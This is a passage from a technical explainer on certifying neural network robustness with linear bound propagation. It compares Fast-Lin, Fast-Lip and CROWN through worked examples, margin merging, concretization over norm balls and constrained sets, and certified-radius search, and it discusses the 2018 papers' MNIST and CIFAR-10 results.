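The upper and lower passes start from the same matrix, W⁽ᵐ⁾. In CROWN, at the first unstable neuron with a nonzero coefficient, one pass uses the upper line and the other uses the lower line. These lines usually have different slopes, so the coefficients of the two passes usually become different there. For f, the final coefficients are (0, 1) in the lower bound and (−0.25, 0.75) in the upper bound. The slopes can also differ between the rows of one matrix. If a neuron adds to one class's score and subtracts from another's, the upper bounds on the two scores use different lines for that neuron.

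Fast-Lin avoids this by making the lines parallel. Whichever line the sign selects, the slope is u/(u − l), so the split into A⁺ and A⁻ has no effect on the coefficients. Steps 2 and 3 reduce to

A ← A D⁽ᵏ⁾ W⁽ᵏ⁾

where D⁽ᵏ⁾ is a diagonal matrix with u/(u − l) for an unstable neuron, 1 for one that is always on and 0 for one that is always off. The same A serves both bounds. Because D⁽ᵏ⁾ is also the same for every output, Weng and colleagues can save the product of a layer's weights and the previous layer's D and reuse it when they bound the next layer.

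In Fast-Lin the signs matter only for the constants. The upper bound collects the upper line's intercept, u|l|/(u − l), from neurons with positive coefficients, and the lower bound collects it from neurons with negative ones. For f this gives

−0.25x1 + 0.75x2 − 1.25 ≤ f ≤ −0.25x1 + 0.75x2 − 0.5

The gap between the two bounds is 0.75 at every x. For any network, the gap is the sum of |A_ji|·u|l|/(u − l) over all unstable neurons, where A_ji is the accumulated coefficient of the neuron's post-activation. The neurons that add most to the gap have a large |A_ji| and a range that extends far on both sides of zero.

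CROWN gives up the shared matrix in exchange for freedom in choosing the lower slopes. These slopes also affect the upper bound on the output, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains, because a neuron with a negative coefficient contributes its lower line to the upper bound. The output g = ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y3) is an example. With a lower slope α for the third neuron, the upper bound is

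g ≤ (0.75 − α)x1 + (0.75 + α)x2 + 1.5 + α

and its maximum over the square is 3 + α for any α up to 0.75. CROWN's rule sets α = 0 here and gets 3, the true maximum. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.25 gives 3.25. A verifier that tunes the slopes therefore tunes them twice, once for the lower bound and once for the upper.

### The resemblance to backpropagation

The backward recursion resembles the gradient backpropagation used in training, which also starts at the output and multiplies by each layer's weights on the way to the input. Li and colleagues report that a bound propagation pass takes about as long as a gradient pass. Backpropagation carries derivatives at one input, while the backward recursion carries a linear bound that holds over the whole input set, along with a constant that backpropagation does not need.

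For ReLU networks, the recursion differs from backpropagation only at unstable neurons. Backpropagation multiplies a neuron's coefficient by 1 if the neuron is on at the given input and by 0 if it is off. The recursion does the same for stable neurons, which are in the same state everywhere in the input set. For an unstable neuron, it multiplies by the slope of the upper or lower line, depending on the coefficient's sign, and this slope can be any number from 0 to 1. If no neuron is unstable, A is the gradient, which is the same at every x in the input set.

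On the square, the gradient of f is (0, 1) where the first neuron is on and (−1, 0) where it is off. CROWN's lower bound on f has coefficients (0, 1) because its lower line for that neuron has slope 1, as if the neuron were always on. The upper line has slope 0.75, so the upper bound's coefficients are three quarters of the first gradient plus one quarter of the second, or (−0.25, 0.75).

### Bounding the margin directly

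Zhang and colleagues and Weng and colleagues both note that it is better to bound the margin with a single pass on the difference between the two scores than to bound each score separately and subtract the other class's upper bound from the correct class's lower bound. The margin between classes c and t is a linear function of the last hidden layer, with weights W_c − W_t and bias b_c − b_t, where the subscripts denote rows of the last layer. So the verifier only has to change the starting point of the recursion. *Certified but Private* writes this for several requirements at once, with A = CW⁽ᵐ⁾ and d = Cb⁽ᵐ⁾, where each row of C describes one linear requirement on the output.

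In the example, the correct class has score g and the other class has score f. On the square, CROWN gives g ≥ −1.5 and f ≤ 0.5, so subtracting the separate bounds proves only that the margin is at least −2. For the merged margin, the z1 terms cancel:

g − f = z2 − z3 ≥ y2 − 0.25y3 − 0.75 = 0.75x1 + 0.25x2 + 1.5

The minimum over the square is 0.5. This is positive, so the merged linear bound certifies every input in the square, which the merged interval bound could not. The same calculation for a ball of radius ε gives a margin of at least 2.5 − 2ε for the merged pass and 3 − 5ε for separate passes, when ε is between ½ and 2. Setting each to zero gives the largest radius that the method can certify:

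| Method | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 1 | Certifies radii up to |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, scores separate | −3 | 0.4 |
| CROWN, scores separate | −2 | 0.6 |
| Intervals, merged margin | 0 | 1 |
| CROWN, merged margin | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Exact | 1 | 2 |

On this network, merging the margin tightens the bound more than switching from intervals to linear bounds does. That may not be typical, since the first neuron has the same weight in both scores and cancels out of the margin. Still, the order of the rows shows how much the bound can loosen when the last step doesn't merge the margin.

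Separate bounds on the two scores are loose partly because they allow the scores to reach their worst values at different inputs. Even perfect bounds on each score would not fix this. On the square, the true minimum of g and the true maximum of f are both 0, so subtracting them gives a lower bound of 0 on the margin, whose true minimum is 1. Exact bounds on the score differences avoid this problem. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* proves that a continuous classifier predicts the same class over the whole ball, with no ties, if and only if the exact upper bound on every other class's score minus the correct class's score is negative.

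Second, separate passes may use both lines of the same neuron. In the example, the lower bound on g uses the lower line of y1 and the upper bound on f uses its upper line, so the difference includes the gap between the two lines, even though the neuron has no effect on the margin. If the lines are fixed, the merged bound at the last hidden layer is at least as high as the difference of the separate bounds for every value of the pre-activations. For Fast-Lin, this remains true back to the input because the gap between parallel lines is constant. For CROWN, the gap varies with y, and carrying it through earlier layers could lose some of the merged bound's advantage, so the same argument gives no guarantee for deeper networks.

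Gowal and colleagues likewise prove that the merged bound is never worse for intervals, and they used the merged layer for both training and verification. Merging is still common practice. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) computes the merged weights for all classes in one matrix product, in which each row holds the correct class's weights minus those of one class. The row for the correct class is zero, so a classifier with ten classes has nine margins to bound.

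## How does a linear bound become a number?

The backward pass ends with a linear function of the input, but the verifier needs a number to reach a verdict. It gets one by taking the minimum of the lower bound, or the maximum of the upper bound, over the whole input set, a step called concretization. The verifier also does this at every hidden neuron, because the neuron's bounds l and u must be numbers too.

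### The minimum over a ball

Let a·x + b be a linear lower bound, where a is one row of the coefficient matrix A. Every x in the ℓp ball of radius ε equals x₀ + δ for some change δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε, so

a·x + b = a·x₀ + b + a·δ

Only the last term depends on the change. Hölder's inequality limits its size:

|a·δ| ≤ ‖a‖q ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The bound therefore never falls below a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖q. This value is the exact minimum, because some δ always reaches it:

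- For p = ∞, q is 1. Every coordinate moves by the full ε, against the sign of its coefficient, and the loss is ε times the sum of the |aᵢ|.
- For p = 2, q is 2. The input moves a distance ε in the direction of −a.
- For p = 1, q is ∞. The whole change goes into the one coordinate with the largest |aᵢ|.

The maximum of an upper bound has the same form with a plus sign. Zhang and colleagues derive the formula from the dual norm, which is the largest value of a·y over all y with ‖y‖p ≤ 1.

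The norm affects only the concretization step, so one program covers every p ≥ 1. Exact verifiers are less flexible. Weng and colleagues point out that Reluplex measures distortion in the ℓ∞ norm and could be extended to ℓ1, but does not easily generalise to other norms. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on verifying neural networks inside feedback systems, still uses the closed formula for concretization because it needs no explicit optimization over the ball.

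The upper bound on f from the previous section, −0.25x1 + 0.75x2 − 0.5, shows the effect of the norm when the input ball is centred at the origin with radius 1.

| Ball | ‖a‖q | Where the bound peaks | Upper bound on f | With l and u recomputed for the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 0.79 | (−0.32, 0.95) | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| ℓ1 | 0.75 | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0 |

The fourth column uses the pre-activation bounds of the square. These remain valid for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls, which lie inside the square, but they are wider than necessary. Over the ℓ2 ball, y1 ranges only from −0.41 to 2.41. Over the ℓ1 ball, it ranges from 0 to 2, so the first neuron is stable and the bound becomes exact. The true maximum of f is 0 for all three balls. In this example, recomputing l and u tightens the bound about as much as changing the norm does.

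The difference between norms is much larger on real inputs. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and all the coefficients have the same absolute value c. A perturbation of radius ε can then change the linear bound by up to 784εc in the ℓ∞ norm, 28εc in the ℓ2 norm and εc in the ℓ1 norm. A certified radius is therefore hard to interpret unless the norm is also given.

### Boxes, pixel limits and image transformations

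The input set can be something other than a ball. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi et al., 2020) defines concretization as minimizing or maximizing a linear function over any set the user supplies. The method is practical whenever this optimization problem is easy to solve.

It is easiest for a box in which coordinate i has its own centre x̂ᵢ and half-width εᵢ. Each coordinate moves to whichever end is worse, so the minimum is

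a·x̂ + b − Σ |aᵢ| εᵢ

This formula also covers an ℓ∞ ball clipped to the valid pixel range. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, a pixel with value 0.02 and a perturbation of 0.1 ranges over [0, 0.12], so its half-width is 0.06 instead of 0.1. A completely black pixel can only get brighter, so its half-width drops to 0.05. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black background, so clipping can make a real difference to the bound.

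Cutting an ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball to the pixel range takes slightly more work. For ℓ1, the worst change goes into the coordinate with the largest |aᵢ| until that coordinate reaches its limit, then into the next largest, until the total change reaches ε. If x2 could not exceed 0.6 in the example, the worst input in the ℓ1 ball would be (−0.4, 0.6), and the upper bound on f would fall from 0.25 to 0.05. For ℓ2, the worst change is −a/λ with each coordinate clipped to its limits, and a one-dimensional search finds the λ that gives the change an ℓ2 norm of ε. A verifier can also ignore the pixel range and get a sound but looser bound, since the uncut ball contains the cut one.

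Some perturbations depend on far fewer parameters than the image has pixels. Brightening adds the same number t to every pixel, so x = x₀ + t(1, …, 1), and a linear bound in x becomes a linear bound in t. In the example, adding t to both inputs turns the upper bound on f into 0.5t − 0.5. For t in [−1, 1], its maximum is 0, which is exact, while the full square gives 0.5. Any transformation that is linear in a few parameters can be handled the same way, as if it were an extra first layer of the network. A rotation is not linear in its angle, so the verifier must first bound each pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle, much as it does for an activation function.

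### Sets with linear constraints

A polytope is a bounded set described by linear inequalities, and minimizing a linear bound over one is a linear program. The program is small, with one variable per input and none for the neurons. However, a verifier needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every hidden neuron, so it may have to solve thousands of these programs.

Such sets arise in branch-and-bound, where a verifier splits a problem into cases. In a case where a neuron is off, its pre-activation y is at most 0, so its linear lower bound must be at most 0 too. This gives a linear constraint on the input. In the running example, the first neuron is off when x1 + x2 + 1 ≤ 0, which leaves a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Over the square, y3 = x1 − x2 − 1 can be as high as 1, but over the triangle it is at most 0. So if the first neuron is off, the third is off too,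 and the network has no unstable neurons left.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, find such bounds without a linear programming solver. They subtract the constraint from the objective, multiplied by some λ ≥ 0, and then concretize over the box as usual. For y3 this gives the expression

(x1 − x2 − 1) − λ(x1 + x2 + 1) = (1 − λ)x1 − (1 + λ)x2 − 1 − λ

When λ ≥ 0, the subtracted term is zero or negative at any input that satisfies the constraint, so the expression is at least y3 there. The expression's maximum over the square is |1 − λ|, so this is an upper bound on y3 at those inputs. The bound is 1 at λ = 0, as before, and 0 at λ = 1, which is the true maximum.

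For a box and a single constraint, the best λ gives the exact answer. This λ is either zero or a value at which one of the coefficients becomes zero, so a program only has to sort these values and check where the bound stops improving. With n inputs, this takes on the order of n log n steps. Zhou and colleagues note that the procedure is equivalent to the greedy solution of the continuous knapsack problem, which fills a bag with the items worth most per kilogram first and may take a fraction of an item.

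With several constraints, the procedure adjusts one multiplier at a time. It may not reach the best bound, but any non-negative multipliers give a valid one. In the paper's comparison, a round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, against 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi limited to ten iterations. Both had mean errors below 0.001. Much of the speed presumably comes from handling many neurons in parallel, which suits this procedure better than it suits a general solver.

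Shrinking the box takes even less computation. Since x2 is at least −1, the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ −1 implies x1 ≤ 0, and by symmetry x2 ≤ 0. Over the new box, [−1, 0]², y3 is again at most 0. In general the box is looser than the constraint. For example, the box allows y1 to reach 1, while the constraint limits y1 to at most 0.

After shrinking the box, the verifier can reuse the stored coefficients of its linear bounds and concretize them again without a new backward pass, because bounds that hold over the original box also hold over any part of it. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that this takes 0.3 seconds per case, while propagating the bounds again can take 10 seconds. Full propagation would give tighter bounds because it recomputes them for the smaller box.

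More exact concretization does not always make verification faster. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) compares exact and approximate bounds over constrained zonotopes, which are linear images of a box with extra linear constraints. With exact bounds, verification finished for no instance within the time limit. Without the limit, it took 823.3 seconds on average, and the exact bounds reduced the average number of cases only from 277.58 to 276.98. The full method in *Clip-and-Verify*, which uses the constraints to tighten bounds throughout the network, cut the number of cases by as much as 96% on some benchmarks. Using the constraints at all seems to matter more than solving for them exactly, though the two experiments used different verifiers and problems.

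### Replacing words within a budget

Input sets can also be discrete. Xu and colleagues consider a sentence classifier and an attacker who may replace up to a fixed number of words with synonyms. The network turns each word into a vector, called its embedding. The linear lower bound is a constant plus the sum, over all words, of the dot product of each word's embedding and the matching coefficients.

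For each position i, let oᵢ be the contribution of the original word and sᵢ the smallest contribution among its allowed substitutes. Let g(i, j) be the lowest total for the first i words when exactly j of them have been replaced. Word i either stays or changes, so

g(i, j) = min( g(i − 1, j) + oᵢ , g(i − 1, j − 1) + sᵢ )

The table starts with g(0, 0) equal to the constant of the linear bound and leaves out combinations with more replacements than words. The concrete lower bound is the smallest entry in the last row whose number of replacements is within the budget.

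Take three words with original contributions 2, −1 and 0.5, best substitutes 0.5, −1.5 and −0.5, and a constant of zero:

| Words covered | No replacement | One replacement | Two replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 |

The lower bounds for budgets of 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 1.5, 0 and −1. With a budget of 1, the attacker's best choice is to replace the first word.

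Sorting is a simpler way to get the same answer as the dynamic program. Replacing word i lowers the total by oᵢ − sᵢ, regardless of what happens to the other words. These reductions are 1.5, 0.5 and 1 for the three words. With a budget of two, the worst case makes the two largest reductions, so the bound is 1.5 − 1.5 − 1 = −1. The worst case never includes a replacement that would raise the total. The dynamic program would be needed if the choices interacted, for example if some replacements used more of the budget than others.

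The budget can affect how many texts are verified. Xu and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on classifying the sentiment of short texts. Its accuracy on unchanged text was 82.0%. The tightest linear bounds they tried verified 65.0% of the texts against one replacement, 51.2% against two and 38.7% against six. Interval bounds verified 0.6% whatever the budget, probably because a separate interval for each number in an embedding cannot express a limit on how many words change. On an ordinarily trained LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, the linear bounds verified no texts even against a single replacement.

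The sorting argument also applies to attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. These attacks form an ℓ0 ball, which is not convex, but a linear function has the same minimum over a closed bounded set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, show that the hull of an ℓ0 ball is its bounding box intersected with a stretched version of an ℓ1 ball, and they compute linear bounds exactly over it. Using the bounding box alone would allow every pixel to change at once. Their method made the leading ℓ0 verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

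### Searching for the certified radius

For one fixed linear bound, the concretized value a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖q falls linearly as ε grows, but solving for the radius at which it reaches zero is unsound. The coefficients come from lines that are valid only between l and u, and l and u widen as ε grows.

The margin g − f from the example shows how the shortcut fails. In the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around the origin, the method gives the lower bound

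0.854x1 + 0.146x2 + 1.793

The linear bound's coefficients have norm 0.866, so solving 1.793 − 0.866ε = 0 gives a radius of 2.07. This radius is too large, because the scores tie at (−2, 0), only 2 from the input. The upper line for the third neuron was computed for a smaller ball, where the pre-activation is at most 0.41. The larger ball contains inputs at which the ReLU rises above that line, so the bound no longer holds.

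If the verifier recomputes l and u for each radius, the margin bound for ε between 0.71 and 2 becomes

2.5 − ε/√2 − √(ε²/2 + ¼)

which is a curve. It reaches zero at ε ≈ 1.70. In a deep network there is no usable formula of this kind, because every layer's bounds depend on the ones before. This is why CROWN, like Fast-Lin, finds the radius by bisection, which only needs the value of the bound at a given ε. In the example it runs as follows:

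1. At ε = 1 the bound is 0.93, so the search tries a larger radius.
2. At ε = 2 the bound is −0.41, so the certified radius lies between 1 and 2.
3. At ε = 1.5 the bound is 0.27, and the interval shrinks to [1.5, 2].
4. At ε = 1.75 the bound is −0.07, and the interval shrinks to [1.5, 1.75].

Each further step halves the interval until it is as short as the user wants. The verifier then reports the lower end, where the bound was positive. Every step recomputes everything from the first layer's l and u to the margin. The same search gives 1.25 for the ℓ∞ norm, as in the previous section, and 2 for the ℓ1 norm. The true distortion is 2 in all three norms, so only the ℓ1 certificate is exact.

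Bisection assumes that a bound that is positive at one radius is also positive at every smaller radius. The true margin has this property, but CROWN's bound need not, because its lower slope can jump between 0 and 1 as l and u change. This affects only how large a radius the search finds, since a positive bound at the final ε proves robustness over the whole ball, regardless of the bounds at other radii.

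Weng and colleagues mention that Wong and Kolter, who derived a closely related method from dual linear programs, instead search for the radius with Newton's method, which also uses the slope of the bound with respect to ε.

The search so far covers one competing class. To certify that no other class can win, the verifier takes the smallest radius over all the other classes. It can also run a single search that requires every margin to be positive at once, which saves computation because all the margins use the same l and u.

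## What did Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN certify?

Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues presented alongside Fast-Lin, derives a certified radius from a bound on how fast the margin can change, instead of from linear bounds propagated through the network. Their experiments and those in the CROWN paper together cover all three methods, mostly on the same networks and images.

### Fast-Lip bounds the gradient

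Let m₀ be the margin at x₀, and suppose that inside the ball of radius ε the margin never changes by more than L per unit of distance. The number L is a local Lipschitz constant. Moving a distance d within the ball lowers the margin by at most L·d, so the margin stays positive while d < m₀/L. Since L is valid only inside the ball, the certified radius is

min(m₀/L, ε)

For perturbations measured in the ℓp norm, L is the largest ℓq norm of the margin's gradient anywhere in the ball, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

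The gradient of a ReLU network depends only on which neurons are on. Trying every on-off pattern would take exponentially long, so Fast-Lip finds the worst pattern for each entry of the gradient separately. With one hidden layer, it works as follows:

1. Run Fast-Lin to get l and u for every hidden neuron, which shows which neurons are always on, always off or unstable.
2. Write entry k of the gradient as the sum of wᵢsᵢWᵢₖ over all neurons i. Here Wᵢₖ is the weight from input k to neuron i, wᵢ is the neuron's weight in the merged margin, and sᵢ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off.
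3. Add up the products wᵢWᵢₖ of the neurons that are always on. Adding all the positive products of unstable neurons gives the entry's largest possible value, and adding all the negative ones gives its smallest.
4. Keep the larger absolute value for each entry. The ℓq norm of the resulting vector is L.

In the running example, the margin g − f = ReLU(y2) − ReLU(y3) equals 2 at the origin. The second neuron is always on in balls of radius up to 2. The third is unstable once the ball is large enough, so the margin's gradient is (1 − s3, s3). Each entry can be 0 or 1, so Fast-Lip uses the vector (1, 1), although the real gradient is always (1, 0) or (0, 1).

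| Norm | L from Fast-Lip | True L | Fast-Lip's radius | Fast-Lin's and CROWN's radius | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.70 | 2 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Fast-Lin and CROWN give the same result here because the unstable neuron has a negative weight in the margin, so only its upper line matters, and both methods use the same upper line.

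### Why the ℓ1 norm suits it

For ℓ∞ perturbations, L is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, so Fast-Lip adds up worst cases that may require the same neuron to be on for one entry and off for another. For ℓ1 perturbations, L is the largest absolute entry. With one hidden layer, step 3 gives the exact maximum of each entry over all on-off patterns of the unstable neurons, so taking the norm doesn't loosen the bound further.

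Linear relaxation can certify much less than the true distortion in the same situation. One example is the margin c − ReLU(x1) − … − ReLU(x10) around the origin. An ℓ1 perturbation of size ε lowers it by at most ε, so the true distortion is c. Fast-Lip computes L = 1 and certifies c. Fast-Lin and CROWN replace each ReLU with its upper line, ½xᵢ + ½ε. The ten intercepts add up to 5ε and the slopes add another ½ε, so both methods certify only c/5.5. Each upper line allows for its neuron's whole range, as if an attacker could change all ten inputs by ε at once. An ℓ∞ attacker can do that, and in the ℓ∞ norm both approaches certify the true distortion, c/10.

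### What goes wrong with more layers

Fast-Lip repeats these steps for each additional hidden layer. With two hidden layers, entry k is the sum of wᵢsᵢYᵢₖ, where Yᵢₖ is the derivative of the pre-activation of neuron i in the second hidden layer with respect to input k. The first round gives only an interval for Yᵢₖ. If the neuron is always on, it contributes wᵢ times this interval. If it is unstable, it may also contribute zero, so Fast-Lip widens the interval to include zero.

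This is interval arithmetic applied to the gradient, and it loses the dependencies between the entries. In the earlier two-hidden-layer example, h = ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), the derivative of p with respect to x1 is s1 − 1, and that of q is s1 − s3. Fast-Lip bounds these separately, by [−1, 0] and [−1, 1], so its lower bound on the derivative of h is −2. Reaching −2 would require the first neuron to be off for p and on for q. Because the neuron has the same state in both, the derivative never falls below −1.

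The multiplications also run faster when they start from the output, as Weng and colleagues point out. The intermediate matrix then has one row per output instead of one column per input, and a classifier has far fewer outputs than inputs.

### How the 2018 experiments worked

Both papers tested fully connected classifiers, also called multilayer perceptrons, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A label such as 3×[1024] means three layers with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. Weng and colleagues count the output layer as one of the three, so two are hidden.

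The certified radii are averages over 100 test images, excluding any that the network misclassified. For each image, the program certified the margin against one other class, usually a random one. Weng and colleagues used at most 15 steps of binary search per image. All methods ran on a single CPU core. Zhang and colleagues reused the earlier paper's ReLU networks, images and target classes, so the two sets of radii can be compared directly.

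A radius certified against one random class can overstate how robust the prediction is, because a smaller perturbation may change the prediction to another class. On the 3×[1024] network, Fast-Lin certified a radius of 0.0222 against a random class but 0.0183 against the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. The figures below are for random classes unless stated otherwise.

### Small networks, where the exact answer is known

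On the 2×[20] MNIST network, the toy classifier from the first section, Fast-Lin certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0309, which was 40% of the exact distortion, and Fast-Lip certified 0.0270. Weng and colleagues also solved a linear program for every neuron, using the whole triangle relaxation, and got 0.0319, only 3% more than Fast-Lin. No choice of lower slopes can certify a larger radius than that linear program, so better slopes could have closed very little of the gap to the exact distortion on this network. Nearly all of the gap comes from relaxing each neuron separately.

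Fast-Lin took 3 milliseconds per image, while the exact verifier Reluplex took 38 seconds. With a second hidden layer of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin took 6 milliseconds and Reluplex took 11.6 hours.

The comparison depends on the norm. For ℓ2 perturbations of the 2×[20] network, the linear program certified 0.918 and Fast-Lin 0.628, a much larger difference than for ℓ∞. For ℓ1, Fast-Lip certified 4.86, more than the linear program (4.68) or Fast-Lin (3.93). This fits the ten-neuron example, where the linear program has the same weakness as Fast-Lin because it uses the same upper lines.

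### Larger networks

For larger networks, exact answers were out of reach, so the papers compare the certificates with the smallest adversarial perturbations that attacks found. These are the ℓ∞ results:

| Network | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Attack | Attack ÷ CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 0.129 | 3.9 |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 0.148 | 5.8 |
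| MNIST 4×[1024] | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 0.130 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 5×[2048] | 0.00030 | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 0.0235 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 6×[2048] | 0.00007 | 0.00090 | 0.00114 | 0.0187 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 7×[1024] | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 0.0218 | 13 |

Fast-Lip's certified radius quickly falls behind Fast-Lin's as networks get deeper. Fast-Lin's is 1.2 times as large on the shallowest network and about 17 times as large on the seven-layer one. Weng and colleagues explain that neurons in the last few layers of a deep network are likely to be unstable, which makes Fast-Lip's bounds too pessimistic. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018), which presents a successor to Fast-Lip, reports that Fast-Lip gives non-trivial bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers.

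In the ℓ1 results, Fast-Lip also fell behind Fast-Lin as depth increased, although it started ahead. On the 2×[1024] network, Fast-Lip certified a radius of 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for a linear program. With one more layer, Fast-Lip certified 2.26 and Fast-Lin 2.60. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, Fast-Lip certified 0.09 and Fast-Lin 0.86.

An older, simpler baseline multiplies the operator norms of the weight matrices, each of which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. The product is a Lipschitz constant for the whole input space. In the ℓ∞ norm, this baseline certified only 0.00007 on the 3×[1024] network. Weng and colleagues write that Fast-Lip outperforms it, but their ℓ2 figures include exceptions, such as the 4×[1024] network, where the product of norms certified 0.177 and Fast-Lip 0.065. This may be because an operator norm measures a matrix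 as a whole, while Fast-Lip combines worst cases entry by entry.

On the larger networks, solving a linear program for every neuron took too long. Weng and colleagues solved one only for the output and took the hidden neurons' bounds l and u from Fast-Lin. On the 3×[1024] network, this certified a radius of 0.0243 in 53 seconds, while Fast-Lin certified 0.0222 in 1.1 seconds. They found even this version infeasible for networks with more than 4,000 neurons.

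### What CROWN's slopes added

CROWN certified a larger ℓ∞ radius than Fast-Lin, by 9% on the 2×[1024] network, 16% on 3×[1024] and 21% on 4×[1024]. On the CIFAR-10 networks the gain was 25 to 27%, and the largest gain in any setting was 28%. The gain probably grows with depth because tighter bounds in one layer allow tighter linear bounds on the activations in the next.

On the 3×[1024] network, CROWN's 0.0258 is also higher than the linear program's 0.0243, even though the linear program keeps both extreme lower lines for each neuron. The linear program used Fast-Lin's pre-activation bounds l and u for the hidden layers, while CROWN computed its own. So on this network, good bounds in the hidden layers helped more than an exact solution at the output. CROWN took 1.4 seconds per image, on a different processor.

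CROWN takes longer than Fast-Lin because it computes a second coefficient matrix. Zhang and colleagues say that the computation time increased by less than a factor of two, but their ℓ∞ timing for the 4×[1024] network is slightly higher, at 3.6 seconds against 1.5 for Fast-Lin, a factor of 2.3. The seven-layer CIFAR-10 network took 16.7 seconds against 9.0.

Even with CROWN, the certified radii on CIFAR-10 are tiny. If pixel values span a range of 1, neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart. CROWN's certified radius of 0.0017 on the seven-layer network is less than half that gap, so it covers no change that could be made to an 8-bit image.

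### Tanh, sigmoid and arctan networks

On 3×[1024] MNIST networks, CROWN certified average ℓ∞ radii of 0.0212 for sigmoid, 0.0136 for arctan and 0.0118 for tanh, compared with 0.0258 for ReLU. On 6×[2048] CIFAR-10 networks, tanh and arctan both reached 0.00055, about half of ReLU's 0.00114. Zhang and colleagues left out the CIFAR-10 sigmoid networks because their accuracy was much worse. Certifying networks with these curved activations took about 20% longer than certifying ReLU networks.

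The depth of these MNIST networks is somewhat uncertain. The paper's appendix lists the same sigmoid, arctan and tanh radii under 4×[1024], where ReLU's radius is only 0.0100, so ReLU has either the largest or the smallest radius depending on which label is correct. The running times support three layers, since the sigmoid, arctan and tanh networks took about 1.8 seconds, much closer to ReLU's 1.4 seconds on three layers than to its 3.6 seconds on four.

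These networks were trained separately, so a smaller certified radius may mean that a network is less robust or that the bounding lines fit its activation function less closely. Attack results could help separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues give none for the networks with curved activations.

### How to read the gap to the attacks

The gap between a certificate and an attack's result can come from a certificate that is too small, an attack perturbation that is too large, or both. The papers can separate these errors only on the toy networks. On 2×[20], the attack was nearly exact, so loose bounds caused almost the whole gap. On 3×[20], Fast-Lin's radius was too small by a factor of 3 and the attack's perturbation was 19% too large. Loose bounds still caused most of the gap, but the attack also got worse with the extra layer.

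If these proportions carried over to the large networks, loose bounds would also account for most of the factors in the table's last column. That is plausible, but nobody could check it without exact values. Weng and colleagues also report CLEVER, which estimates the distortion from sampled gradients, without a guarantee. On the 3×[1024] network it gave 0.072, between Fast-Lin's 0.022 and the attack's 0.148. But on 2×[20] it gave 0.043 where the exact value was 0.078, so it is a poor guide to the exact value.

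The certified radius also depends heavily on how the network was trained. Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement on networks trained on adversarial examples with ε = 0.3. Fast-Lin's radius on the 3×[1024] network rose from 0.022 to 0.173, while test accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.3%. On 4×[1024] the radius rose from 0.008 to 0.112. These are quite large increases for a training method that does not optimize the bound. Defensive distillation, another defence, raised the two radii only to 0.038 and 0.020. The adversarially trained networks are presumably more robust, and their bounds may also be tighter, but we cannot tell from these figures alone how much each effect contributes.

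### Which limits later work has moved

Later verifiers tune the lower slopes instead of fixing them by a rule, and they split unstable neurons into cases when a bound is too loose. They also run on graphics processors instead of one CPU core, so the times above are mainly of historical interest.

RecurJac improved the gradient approach and works for any activation function whose slope is never negative and has an upper limit, including tanh and sigmoid. It uses the gradient bounds it has already computed to find unstable neurons whose worst state it can fix without changing the final bound. It then merges these neurons into the neighbouring weight matrix, which leaves a shallower network to bound, and repeats the process. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh report Lipschitz constants up to two orders of magnitude smaller than earlier ones, with at most H times as much computation as Fast-Lip for a network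 of depth H. For a two-layer ReLU network, however, RecurJac reduces to Fast-Lip, so it would still give L = 2 for the running example in the ℓ∞ norm.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, combined the two approaches. They treat the gradient calculation as an extension of the network and apply linear bound propagation to it, with separate linear relaxations for the new nonlinear steps, which are the multiplication by each neuron's slope and the final norm. In the example, the gradient entries, 1 − s3 and s3, are never negative, so they equal their absolute values. Propagating their sum backwards cancels s3 before any worst-case value is taken, which gives L = 1 and a certified radius of 2, the exact answer.

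Shi and colleagues show that RecurJac is a special case of their method that uses looser interval bounds, and they add branch-and-bound to tighten the result when time allows. Their method scales to convolutional networks that earlier methods of this kind could not handle. But it computes only ℓ∞ constants, while Fast-Lip's best results were for ℓ1.

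## Which way should bounds travel, and what does it cost?

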